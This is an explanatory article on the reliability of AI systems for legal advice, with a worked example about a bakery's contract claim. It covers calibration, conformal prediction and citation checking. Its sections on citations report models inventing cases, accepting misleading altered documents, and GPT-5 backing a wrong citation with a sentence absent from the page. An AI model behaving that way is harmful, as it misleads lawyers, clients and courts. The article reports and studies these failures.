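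Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a more promising way to use inconsistency, in content moderation. A model judges a post under several paraphrases of the same policy, and if the verdicts differ, the system sends the post to the people who wrote the policy. A law firm could do the same with paraphrases of a legal question, but it would first have to test the method on questions its lawyers regard as settled. If the answers differed on most of those too, the method would send almost everything to the lawyers without helping them identify which points are open.

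### Do models hesitate where people disagree?

A model could also signal disagreement by choosing an answer such as "hard to say". *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 220 US Supreme Court opinions. For each opinion, the models answered 14 questions about the judge's approach, such as whether the judge followed the text of a law or its purpose. Every question offered two opposing answers and "Unknown/Hard to Say". Three annotators with legal training answered the same questions.

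All ten models chose "Unknown/Hard to Say" more often when the annotators had split two to one than when they were unanimous, and more often still when all three gave different answers. This is better evidence than a model changing its answers, because it compares questions on which people disagreed with those on which they agreed. But the questions were about how to classify a judge's reasoning. A model that expresses uncertainty about whether an opinion is formalist or pragmatic may not do so about whether "consequential loss" includes lost profits.

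*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026), a study of school mathematics, shows the limits of such hesitation. Three small models judged whether students had shown that they understood a concept, and stated their confidence. Three experts had made the same 2,100 judgments. They all agreed on 1,887 and split two to one on the other 213. The study treated the majority view as correct.

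| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Experts unanimous | Experts split |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 91% | 83% |
| AUROC | 0.876 | 0.620 |
| ECE | 0.051 | 0.209 |

Haiku was less confident where the experts disagreed, as Zheng and colleagues' results would suggest. But in those cases, its confidence was a weak predictor of whether it agreed with the majority. Burleigh points out that the majority label is an imperfect measure of the truth when experts are split, so some of the model's uncertainty was appropriate. The fall in AUROC may therefore reflect poor labels as well as a poor confidence score.

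The drop in confidence was also small. Confidence on split judgments still averaged 83%, so a firm that sent a lawyer only the judgments scoring below 80% could miss many of the points on which experts disagree. Another small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, averaged 99% confidence on unanimous judgments and 98% on split ones. A lawyer could use an unusually low score as a reason to look for conflicting decisions, but a high score would not show that there are none.

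How a person asks a question also affects whether a model stays neutral. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected questions on which people are known to disagree, including moral dilemmas, matters of taste and unsolved scientific problems. In early trials, GPT-4o often picked a side unless the prompt offered a neutral answer. The researchers then gave five models a neutral option throughout. The models were fairly neutral when they answered directly, but much more likely to take a side when they had to judge between two written positions or oversee a debate.

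For the bakery's memo, this suggests asking whether the courts have disagreed before asking which party should win. One way to do this is to use a form with a space for "courts on each side". This can't guarantee a good answer, since the decision model Jev hardly ever chose "cannot be determined" when it had the option.

### Forecasts that depend on memory or advocacy

A model's forecast for a contested point can look accurate because the model has memorized the case. In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues gave models the facts and central question of Supreme Court cases without naming the judge or describing the judge's approach. The models picked the winning side in 91% of the cases, compared with 57% for always giving the more common answer. The researchers attribute this to memorization of the published decisions. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's disguised cases, the models matched the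 court about half the time. The two studies used different courts and generations of model, so the gap is only suggestive. Even so, a firm should test forecasts on cases decided after the model's training ended.

A forecast can also depend on who wrote the arguments. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) asked whether models acting as judges decide hard cases on the merits or favour the better advocate. They used 15 appellate decisions with dissents, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models of varying skill wrote arguments for both sides of every case. Twenty judges, counting each reasoning setting of a model separately, then chose a winner. They read the facts and one argument for each party, with the two arguments always written by different models.

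Because the researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, a judge that ignored the quality of the arguments should let each advocate win half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured the departure from half:

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the number of cases each advocate won, and n is the number they argued against each other. If one advocate wins 75 out of 100 cases, p is 0.25. If each wins 50, p is 0.

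Every judge favoured some advocates over others. Averaged over all pairings, the stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, its win rate was lowest, at 63%, with GPT-5 nano judging with minimal reasoning. It won 67% of the time with Gemini 3 Pro as judge and 73% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, both with a large allowance for reasoning, and about 90% with DeepSeek's ordinary chat model.

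Suttle and Lillis emphasise that a judge ought to be open to persuasion, because otherwise hearing the parties would be pointless. A low score could mean that a model decides on the merits, or that it can't distinguish a strong argument from a weak one. Their further tests suggest that the second explanation applies to at least some models. GPT-5 nano's low score is therefore no reason to prefer it to Gemini.

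The researchers also tried giving the advocates a summary of the arguments made in the real case. If weaker advocates had been losing because they overlooked good arguments, this should have narrowed the gap. The gap narrowed for some judges and widened for others, so overlooked arguments cannot be the whole explanation.

The bakery's lawyer could run into this problem without noticing. If she gives the system her own polished argument about the exclusion clause but only a two-line summary of the supplier's position, a forecast of "likely to succeed" may partly reflect the quality of her drafting. She could ask the system to write the best case for each side at similar length and make a forecast from those, then ask again with the two cases in reverse order. If the forecast changes, she shouldn't base a settlement on it.

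### Should a model interpret the words at all?

Some judges have begun to consult models. The *Snell* case concerned whether an insurance policy that covered a contractor's "landscaping" applied to installing a trampoline in the ground. Judge Kevin Newsom, of a US federal appeals court, asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. In an animal-cruelty case in the District of Columbia, Judge Joshua Deahl asked a model whether a dog would come to harm if someone left it in a car for more than an hour in 98-degree heat, as a test of what counts as common knowledge.

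The first argument for using models to interpret legal texts is that the alternatives are weak. When a law or contract should mean what an ordinary reader would take it to mean, judges usually rely on intuition and dictionaries, and a judge can look through several dictionaries until one supports the preferred result. In *Costello*, a 2012 case about harboring under § 1324, Judge Richard Posner compared the number of Google results for phrases such as "harboring fugitives" and "harboring guests". Newsom argued that models can predict how ordinary people use words because they learn from everything from novels to online comments. Supporters add that models could make interpretation cheaper and more consistent. In a later case, Newsom more modestly described models as an aid to use alongside dictionaries.

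Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that asking a model for "the" ordinary meaning assumes that there is only one. "Landscaping" could mean improving the look of a garden, looking after its plants or changing the shape of the land. The dispute in *Snell* was about which of these the policy covered. One ChatGPT prompt produced the answer that installing a trampoline can be part of landscaping, and other prompts produced the opposite answer. Either answer looks like a fact about English and doesn't show the reader the meanings that the model left out. A more reliable model would make this worse, because it would leave them out more consistently.

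Purushothama and colleagues tested the supporters' claim by comparing models' answers with existing judgments from about 30 people on each insurance dispute. GPT-4 did best, and its probabilities for one version of the question explained 60% of the variation in how people divided (an R² of 0.60). With a cut-off chosen afterwards to fit the human answers, these probabilities predicted the majority view in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". In one dispute, a bathtub full of paint cracked and the paint damaged the owner's walls. GPT-4 gave a high probability to treating the paint as a flow of water from an "internal source", but only 17% of people thought the policy covered the damage.

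The researchers conclude that the models are not ready for this use. They also warn that a party could try different prompts until one gives the answer it wants, much as a judge can choose among dictionaries. But they tested mostly older and smaller models, and they did not give the same disputes to judges with dictionaries, so their results do not show which method is worse. The 60% figure also suggests that it would be better to ask a model how many readers would take "landscaping" to include a trampoline, because an accurate estimate would show the disagreement that a yes-or-no answer hides. Until models can make such estimates reliably, a court can survey ordinary readers, as the people who collected the original insurance data did.

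Even a perfect survey would be of limited use to the bakery. Courts have issued conflicting decisions on "consequential loss" as a term in commercial contracts, and the trial judge will care more about those decisions than about what most people would say. The system could show several interpretations side by side with a short reason for each, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest, and add the courts that have adopted them. This would still be needed if several models agreed. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment, any two models chose the same party in 70% to 79% of comparisons, even though every question had divided the judges.

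## How should predictions and estimates be stated?

The bakery has to decide whether to sue before any court rules on the exclusion clause, so it needs a forecast of the result and an estimate of how much it would recover if it won. The first memo stated both as facts: the court "will find the supplier liable" and the lost profits "are $240,000". The revised memo only added "probably" to each.

### What a checkable estimate contains

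A checkable estimate states the event, a date, a probability or range, the past cases behind it, and the assumptions that would change it. For the bakery's claim, with invented figures, it might read:

> If the case does not settle, there is a 60% chance that the trial court will give judgment for the bakery by 31 December 2028. Buyers won 24 of the 40 claims over faulty equipment that courts in this state decided between 2018 and 2025. The file does not show who installed the oven; the chance is about 75% if the supplier did and about 45% if the bakery's own electrician did.

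"Judgment for the bakery" is easier to check than "success", which could include a disappointing settlement. Without a date, the forecast cannot be proven wrong while the case is pending.

An estimated amount should be given as a range, with the probability that the true figure falls inside it. Suppose the bakery lost $40,000 in one of the two months with records and $56,000 in the other. Over five months, those rates give a loss of $200,000 to $280,000, but a reader can't tell whether the true figure should fall inside such a range half the time or nearly always. Estimates of time also need a range and a probability, because a reader can check "an 80% chance of a judgment 14 to 26 months after filing" but not "about two years."

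Some amounts have only a few possible values. If a tax authority may disallow a deduction, the client will owe either nothing or, say, $100,000. If the chance of losing the deduction is 30%, the average is $30,000, which the client will never owe. The adviser should therefore give both amounts and their probabilities.

### What the range means for a settlement

Suppose the bakery's whole claim, including the price of the oven, is worth $400,000, and suing will cost $50,000 whether the bakery wins or loses. At a 60% chance of winning, the lawsuit is worth 0.6 × $400,000 − $50,000 = $190,000 on average. It is worth $130,000 at 45% and $250,000 at 75%.

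If the supplier offers $170,000, suing looks better based on the single figure of $190,000, but given the range, the offer could be either too low or generous. The lawyer can also calculate that suing beats the offer, on average, only if the chance of winning is above ($170,000 + $50,000) / $400,000, or 55%. She can then judge whether the chance is above or below 55% without forecasting it precisely.

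The average also does not show the risk. The bakery will end up either $350,000 better off or $50,000 worse off, and an owner whose business could not survive the loss might sensibly accept less than $170,000.

### Choosing the comparison group

Lawyers usually pick comparable cases from memory, but Lera and colleagues used a program. For each filing, it found the 10, 50 and 1,000 most similar cases that had ended before that filing, and recorded how often plaintiffs had won in each group. The choice of group matters a great deal. Across all the cases in their data, plaintiffs won only 22%, lost 44% and settled 34%.

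Tort claims were the easiest to predict, and business, intellectual property and property disputes were the hardest. Cases with a company on either side were also harder to predict. The model assigned a probability above 90% to a win or a loss in only about one filing in twenty. A system that regularly gives probabilities of 90% for commercial disputes therefore needs a very good record to justify them.

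Decided cases are a poor sample of disputes in general, as George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained in 1984. Parties who roughly agree on who would win tend to settle to save the cost of a trial. The cases that reach judgment are therefore disproportionately close. For example, in 100 disputes over faulty ovens, the supplier might pay in 70 because the buyer has a strong case. If the other 30 are close and go to trial, and buyers win 15, a system that learned only from judgments would give every buyer a 50% chance, including those with strong cases.

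Priest and Klein also predicted that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs would win about half of all trials. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, report that most other models of litigation do not support that figure, though nearly all of them agree that litigated disputes are not a random sample. A win rate is a weak test of the theory, since a 50% rate could come from equal numbers of certain winners and certain losers. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, instead tested the theory with forecasts made before the decision. For one term of the US Supreme Court, most of the predicted chances of reversal were a little above 50%, with few sure losers. But that court chooses its own cases, so the result is weak evidence about trial courts.

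Lera and colleagues found a less consistent relationship between uncertainty and settlement in ordinary litigation. About a quarter of the most predictable filings came from cases that settled, compared with more than half of those with low to intermediate uncertainty and a third of the most uncertain. Very clear cases may end without a settlement because the defendant doesn't respond or the court dismisses the claim. The way they measured uncertainty also explains part of the pattern, because settlement was one of the outcomes they were forecasting.

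A memo should state whether its comparison group includes settled and abandoned claims, and when the information about each case dates from. Many published forecasting studies use the facts found in the court's judgment, which no lawyer has when the client asks whether to sue.

### How well do lawyers forecast their own cases?

Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked US lawyers to pick a case due for trial within 6 to 12 months, state the minimum result they would count as a win, and estimate the probability of achieving it. The researchers followed up 481 of the cases. The lawyers' average estimate was 64%, and they met their goals in 57% of cases.

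The average gap is modest, but the errors were larger at both ends. Lawyers who put their chances at 45% or lower gave an average estimate of 27% but succeeded 48% of the time. Estimates between 46% and 65% were about right, and higher ones were overconfident. The most confident civil lawyers expected to succeed 81% of the time but did so 63% of the time. More confident lawyers did succeed more often, but by much less than the differences in their estimates would suggest.

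Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were as overconfident as the rest. Experience may not have helped partly because lawyers misremembered their goals. After their cases ended, they said they had met their minimum goals 66% of the time, nine percentage points more than when the outcomes were compared with their original answers. Recording a dated forecast in the case file would make that mistake harder to make.

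The analysis excludes 378 of the 859 lawyers who gave a forecast, mostly because courts had postponed their trials beyond the end of the study. The lawyers also set their own goals, so a lawyer could score well by setting a low one.

Lawyers choose their clients, which makes it hard to tell whether representing a side biases their predictions. Spamann (2020) avoided this problem in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* by randomly assigning 391 law students to argue for one side or act as judge in a mock Supreme Court hearing. Half the students who argued for the government predicted it would win, compared with a fifth of those who argued against it. Most had received their roles less than an hour earlier. Reminding students to answer as a "neutral, sober observer" made no detectable difference, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect.

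Listing the weaknesses of a case has had mixed results in correcting the bias. Spamann cites a 1997 experiment in which it eliminated the bias, but the participants were not lawyers. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked 212 of the lawyers in their study to give reasons they might fail, and then to estimate their chances of success. Their average estimate was 64%, the same as that of the other lawyers.

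Forecasters with no client may do better. In the Supreme Court term Stiglitz studied, the leading pool of human predictions got 76% of cases right, and Stiglitz's model got 82%. The pool was better at predicting individual justices' votes, getting 80% right to the model's 74%. The comparison covers only one term, which has few cases. Neither result shows how an AI system would compare with the bakery's lawyer on a contract claim, but both suggest that she should ask someone outside the case for a forecast before she sees the system's.

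### Conformal prediction

An AI system's probabilities can be as inaccurate as a lawyer's. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s, corrects for this using the model's record on past cases. It returns a list of possible outcomes that should include the true one at a chosen rate. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that the method works with whatever forecasting model the user already has.

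Suppose a law firm has a model that gives the chances of winning and losing, and 99 decided cases that the model has never seen. The firm scores each case as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so worse predictions get higher scores. If the model gave the client an 80% chance of winning, the score is 0.2 if the client won and 0.8 if the client lost.

The firm then sorts the scores. If it will accept a 10% error rate, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score, say 0.65. For a new case, the firm works out the score each outcome would get and returns every outcome whose score does not exceed the cut-off. A client with an 85% chance of winning gets the answer "win", because a loss would score 0.85. The bakery's 60% chance gives scores of 0.4 for a win and 0.6 for a loss, so the answer is "win or lose".

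The cut-off is the 90th score because the new case brings the total to 100. If the new case resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In general, with n past cases and an error target of α, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. When there are too few cases, that position doesn't exist and the method has to return every possible outcome, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out. A 10% target needs at least nine cases.

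A firm could instead list outcomes using the model's probabilities alone, but *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (2021) notes that such a list has no guarantee, because the probabilities are only estimates.

The method also works for amounts. If the firm has 99 past damages estimates and the 90th smallest error was 35%, the range around an estimate of $240,000 is $156,000 to $324,000.

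This guarantee, called coverage, means that on average at least 90% of the lists will contain the true outcome. It holds even if the model is poor, though a poor model will produce longer lists. The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the old ones. If the state's highest court settled the meaning of "consequential loss", for example, the firm's 99 cases would no longer be a sound basis for forecasts about the clause.

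"On average" here means averaged over possible sets of past cases as well as over new cases. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) contrasts this with a stricter guarantee, under which coverage would reach the target for most individual sets of past cases. With 99 past cases, one firm's actual coverage would usually be between 84% and 95%.

Coverage is an average across cases, so it doesn't give the chance that a prediction for a particular client is right. A method that is right on 98% of easy cases and 58% of hard ones has 90% coverage if four-fifths of cases are easy, but the bakery's case may be a hard one. Single answers are also right less often than the coverage rate. "Win or lose" can't be wrong when those are the only outcomes, so every error falls on the cases that got one answer. If half the cases get "win or lose", 20% of the single answers can be wrong and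 coverage will still be 90%.

"Win or lose" means that the model's record is not good enough to rule out either result at the error rate the lawyer chose, so she should plan for both. A system forced to name one outcome would have given "win" and left out a 40% chance of losing. Sometimes no outcome passes the cut-off, and the list is empty. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) treats an empty list as a sign that the case is too unusual to classify.

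### A test on human rights cases

Some legal software developers propose combining conformal prediction with other ways of handling uncertainty to get better forecasts. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, tested this on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The task was to predict from the paragraphs of facts whether the Court had found at least one violation.

The Court had found a violation in 90% of the 1,000 test cases, so Saka gave the language models a balanced sample of 200. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each gave a probability for the whole case and scored every paragraph for how strongly it suggested a violation. Saka then fused the paragraph scores into one probability or averaged them.

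| Method | AUROC, Opus 4.8 | AUROC, GPT-5.5 | ECE, Opus 4.8 | ECE, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability for the case | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Paragraph scores, fused | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Paragraph scores, averaged | – | – | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Fusion did not improve the ranking of cases, and it made calibration much worse. A simple program that scored paragraphs by word frequency also reached an AUROC of 0.83 with fusion and 0.84 with plain averaging.

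One of the fusion methods was Dempster-Shafer theory, which splits the weight of each piece of evidence between an outcome and "don't know". Combining the pieces shrinks the "don't know" share quickly. If five paragraphs are each scored 60% for a violation and 40% for "don't know", the combined "don't know" share is 0.4⁵, about 1%, and the support for a violation is 99%, even if all five describe the same event. The Court's cases averaged more than 20 paragraphs. On the full test set, using the word-frequency scores, Dempster-Shafer fusion had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance. When it led to a single answer, that answer was wrong about three-quarters of the time.

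Calibration worsened mainly because of another method, Bayesian updating, which starts from a base rate and adjusts the odds with each new fact. Saka's version took its base rate of 89.8% from the training cases, but only half the cases in the balanced sample were violations. The formula also divided each paragraph's odds of a violation by the base rate's odds. A paragraph scored at 0.70 has odds of 2.3 to 1, which the formula divided by 8.8, so the paragraph cut the running odds to about a quarter of their previous value.

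In one case, a man had lost a paternity claim because he brought it too late, and the Court found a violation. Opus put the chance of a violation at 70%, and its paragraph scores averaged 79%. Combining the same scores by Bayesian updating gave 12%. Saka says the mismatched base rate pulls forecasts towards the more common outcome, but here it pulled the forecast away from that outcome, because most of the paragraphs scored below 89.8%.

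Weakening each update according to the number of paragraphs brought the paternity forecast back to 69%. A single-parameter correction removed nearly all the calibration error, although in the graph showing this, the correction was tested on the same cases used to fit it. Averaging the scores would have avoided the problem.

Conformal prediction met its target throughout. With a 90% target, its lists of possible outcomes contained the true one in 91% of cases for Opus and 92% for GPT-5.5. Even Dempster-Shafer fusion met the target, because most of its lists contained both outcomes.

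Saka also used the lists to decide which cases needed a human reviewer. The final, tuned version dropped Dempster-Shafer fusion, recalibrated the scores and set a separate threshold for each outcome. With a 95% target, it decided 14% of cases without a reviewer and got 96.8% of those right. The untuned version decided 29% and got 86% of those right, which is less accurate than answering "violation" for every case in the full set. But the tuned version could not guarantee its accuracy on the rarer outcome, no violation. When it predicted that outcome, its error rate exceeded the limit in 46% of repeated trials, because each trial had too few such cases to learn from.

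Saka works for a legal AI company, and the test covers one court and one yes-or-no question. The facts given to the models also came from the Court's judgments, which the judges wrote after deciding each case. The bakery's lawyer would have only the bakery's version of events and some of the supplier's emails.

### When facts are missing

A system's confidence should depend on whether the file contains the facts that decide the question. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, call the information available at a given moment an evidence state. They require confidence to change by the same amount as the chance of a right answer:

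c(new) − c(old) ≈ p(new) − p(old)

A model can be calibrated overall even if its confidence doesn't match its actual success rate on each type of file. For example, if a model is right 10% of the time on half-complete files and 90% of the time on complete ones, and it handled equal numbers of each, it could report 50% confidence on every file and still be calibrated.

Li and colleagues tested this by giving models many versions of the same problem, each with different pieces of evidence removed. The problems were medical cases and general questions that require linking facts from three paragraphs. They sampled ten answers to each version to find the success rate. They measured confidence before the model answered, from the probability it gave to answering now instead of asking for more evidence.

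Untrained models became more confident with almost any relevant addition. On one type of question, a model with two of the three necessary paragraphs had a confidence of 0.71 but was right only 6% of the time. After training to match the success rates, its confidence was 0.16. In a medical case, a newborn had a blocked bowel:

| Evidence shown | Success rate | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
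|---|---|---|---|
| History | 20% | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and X-ray | 40% | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 100% | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The X-ray showed a blockage but not its cause, which only the biopsy could confirm. Training reduced the Brier score by 20% to 60% across four models and three sets of questions, but an estimate of 0.50 is still too high for a 20% success rate. Training one of the models only on complete files worked less well on every measure, because the model learned which problems were hard but was never shown files with missing facts.

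None of the questions were about law, and Li and colleagues chose the evidence in advance instead of letting the model ask for it. The idea might still apply to a legal case such as the bakery's. Ten more complaint emails would make the file longer but add no information about lost profits, so the damages range should stay as wide as before, whereas the missing three months of sales records should narrow it.

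The liability forecast depends on who installed the oven, which the lawyer doesn't yet know. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the forecast is the average of 75% and 45%, which is 60%. If she reports only the 60%, the bakery won't know that the installation report could move it by 15 points in either direction. She can also calculate how much finding the report is worth. Without it, the bakery's best choice is to refuse the $170,000 offer and sue, which is worth $190,000 on average. If she finds the report while the offer is still open, the bakery can sue if the chance is 75% (worth $250,000) and settle for $170,000 if it is 45%. That averages $210,000, so the report is worth looking for if it costs less than $20,000 to find.

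## Can a system detect missing authority and weak reasoning?

The bakery's lawyer knows whom to ask for a missing installation report, but she has no such clue when a memo leaves out a court decision or misstates one it cites. Lawyers call the statutes and decisions that support a legal statement its authority. A system can find some errors in authority by checking a record, such as a database of decisions, but it has to repeat the research or the reasoning to find others.

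Suppose the next draft of the bakery's memo adds a citation to each legal point. The new draft could go wrong in five ways.

| Error | Example in the bakery's memo | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A decision on the exclusion clause that no court ever issued | Look up the citation |
| Unsupported citation | A real decision about late delivery, cited as allowing lost profits | Read the cited page |
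| Overruled or non-binding source | A decision that a higher court has since overruled, or one from another state presented as binding | Look up the court and the decision's later history |
| Omitted source | No mention of an appellate decision that favours the supplier | Redo the search |
| Inference that does not follow | The step from unanswered invoices to unanswered complaints | Redo the reasoning |

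Anyone with a good legal database can confirm whether a cited decision exists. Checking that the decision supports the claim takes longer, because it means reading the cited page and may require judgment about, for example, whether a ruling on delivery vans supports a claim about ovens. Databases show when a higher court has overruled a decision, but they can miss a later case that undermines it without naming it. They have no entry to compare with the draft to find an omitted case or a bad inference.

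### How often do these errors happen?

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI system made up. According to Demir, the list held 2,203 cases on 19 October 2026, including 1,264 from that year. In 933 cases (42%), someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support.

These figures can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI over the same period or how many errors went unnoticed. Charlotin says the list does not cover every fake citation. It probably undercounts unsupported citations especially, since an opponent can expose an invented case with one search but has to read a real one to see that it doesn't support the claim. The growth in 2026 could reflect more use of AI, more careless use, or closer checking by judges.

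Measuring an error rate requires someone to check every answer a system gives. Varun Magesh and colleagues did this in 2024 for commercial tools that search a legal database before answering, and found that the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* still quotes that range, although the products tested are now two years old.

In a newer test, reported in *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) wrote 92 drafting requests modelled on filings that had contained fake citations. They gave these to eight versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI had offered free users between 2023 and 2025. They looked up more than 8,000 citations and counted one as invented if the case did not exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases. The share of citations that were invented fell from around 25% for early versions to 1.2% for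 a 2024 release of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1. If such errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one invented citation at the lower rate and 74% at the higher.

The count leaves out real cases cited for the wrong point, so the full error rate must be higher. Newer versions also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check.

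### How well do automatic checkers work?

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI systems can catch these errors. They took 1,000 excerpts from US appellate briefs filed before 2022, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 case summaries written by language models. The systems could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. GPT-5 ran in software the researchers adapted for the task, and Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code.

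| Type of error | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 94% |
| Name and reference do not match | 100% | 84% |
| Quotation altered by a word or two | 95% | 72% |
| Case does not support the point | 83% | 66% |
| Wrong page number | 53% | 4% |

GPT-5 found more errors partly because it flagged more passages. Only 41% of its flags were correct, compared with 76% for Opus. Some of the false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener, a free database in which a lookup failed to find 132 of the test's genuine citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of these as errors, GPT-5 25% and Opus 11%. In one case, GPT-5 could not find a South Carolina decision in the database but correctly accepted it after finding a document from another court that cited it. A checker should therefore report "not found in CourtListener", and report "does not exist" only after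 searching a complete database.

Missing data also explains some of the poor results on page numbers, because about a fifth of the opinions the systems retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. Verma (2026) avoided this problem in *Is this Citation on Point?* by giving models the text of the cited page. When he replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the errors. When he kept the case and changed only the page, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Legal analysts who reviewed a sample agreed with his labels 84% to 88% of the time, so a few of the substituted pages may have supported the point by chance.

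One altered citation, for a quotation about reading statements in context, pointed to a page about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported it with a sentence that was not on the page. When GPT-5 missed an altered citation that came with a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time. An ordinary text search would have caught most of those errors with very little computation, though it would need to allow for brackets and omitted words.

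Models are worse at spotting claims that a decision does not address than claims it contradicts. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of recent decisions from New York's highest court, along with claims about them. The models wrongly accepted 4.3% of the claims that a decision contradicted and 15.4% of those it did not address. They did worst on claims that a decision had discussed an earlier case when it had never mentioned that case.

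Models sometimes relied on legal knowledge that was not in the opinion. One decision upheld a conviction under a numbered section of New York's traffic law, and most of the models accepted a claim that the case involved leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was hurt. The section does cover that offense, but the opinion does not state it. Many lawyers would accept the claim too, so strict marking accounts for part of the 15.4%.

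### When none of the available cases is right

A search for authority on the bakery's exclusion clause could return five decisions, none of which supports the memo's point. A good system would then report that none was suitable. Demir tested this with the 5,314 test passages in CaseHOLD, a larger dataset drawn from US court opinions. Each passage cites a case, and the model has to pick that case's holding (what the court decided) from five options. Demir added a "none of these" option. In 1,670 passages, he also replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so that "none of these" became the right answer.

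| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|
| Jev (decision model) | 30% | 26% |
| d1-ultra (decision model) | 41% | 10% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 57% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81% | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 2% |

The six text-writing models picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of the altered items. Jev did so least often, but it also rejected a correct holding about a quarter of the time. Gemini struck a better balance for most purposes, picking wrong holdings slightly more often than Jev but rejecting correct ones far less often. But a decision model gives a probability for "none", so a firm can choose its own threshold for that answer.

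Asking a model for its confidence did not reveal which of its answers were wrong. In a trial on 1,000 items, GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence averaged 91% when it chose a holding even though none of the options was correct.

Training for accuracy did not make a model more cautious either. Demir trained two copies of the small model Qwen3-8B, one to imitate Jev's probabilities and the other to give the correct answers. The copy trained on correct answers was more accurate overall (75% against 64%), but it picked a wrong holding more often when none was right (38% against 31%). A buyer who compared only accuracy would choose the copy more likely to supply a bad citation in such cases.

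Demir set the share of items missing the correct holding at 31%. How often it is missing from a real search depends on the database and the question. The test also covers only one way for authority to be missing, since every substitute was a genuine holding.

### Outdated and non-binding law

A system may find the right document but fail to detect that the law has changed. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on how one European Union act affects another, for example by repealing it or extending the period in which it applies. A language model wrote the 1,127 multiple-choice questions from pairs of acts dating from 1953 to 2025. The seven models answered without the documents, then with the correct documents, then with altered versions. The altered versions had different details, such as a date or the scope of an act, that pointed to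 a wrong answer without stating it.

| Model | No documents | Correct documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 98% | 14% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 63% | 93% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 68% | 32% |

Guessing would have scored about 25%, so the altered documents misled the two larger models rather than just confusing them. Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models rely too readily on official-looking text, and that the problem is worse in law than in medicine. Their figures give mixed support for that comparison, because four of the seven models did worse with altered medical text than with altered legal text.

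Although a convincingly altered regulation might mislead a lawyer too, the prompt allowed the models to disregard text that seemed misleading. Gemini had answered 71% of the questions correctly from memory, so the altered text must have changed many of its answers from right to wrong.

A developer should therefore not rely on a model to detect that a provision is out of date. The system can get the provision's current status from an official record and pass it to the model with the text. The EU's legal database links each act to those that amend or repeal it. Gemini answered 99% of the questions about repeals correctly when it was given the correct documents. This approach is harder to implement cheaply in the United States. Liu and colleagues note that free databases such as CourtListener do not show whether a decision is still good law, so a system needs access to a commercial service that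 does.

Whether a source is binding depends mostly on which court decided it, and software can look that up. A dissent is an exception because it isn't binding but appears in the same document as a ruling that is. When Demir and Canbaz attributed the majority's ruling to a dissenting judge, or a dissent to the majority, the seven models detected the error 86% of the time on average, and two of them did so only 77% of the time.

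### Looking for what the draft leaves out

Leaving out a decision can be serious. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer must tell the court about controlling authority directly against the client's position if the other side has not.

To find an omitted decision, the system has to search again, preferably from a different starting point. For the bakery, it could search for decisions in which a supplier successfully relied on a similar clause, then look for later cases that cite the ones already in the memo. This is more useful than asking the system whether its research is complete, because the lawyer can read any relevant case it finds.

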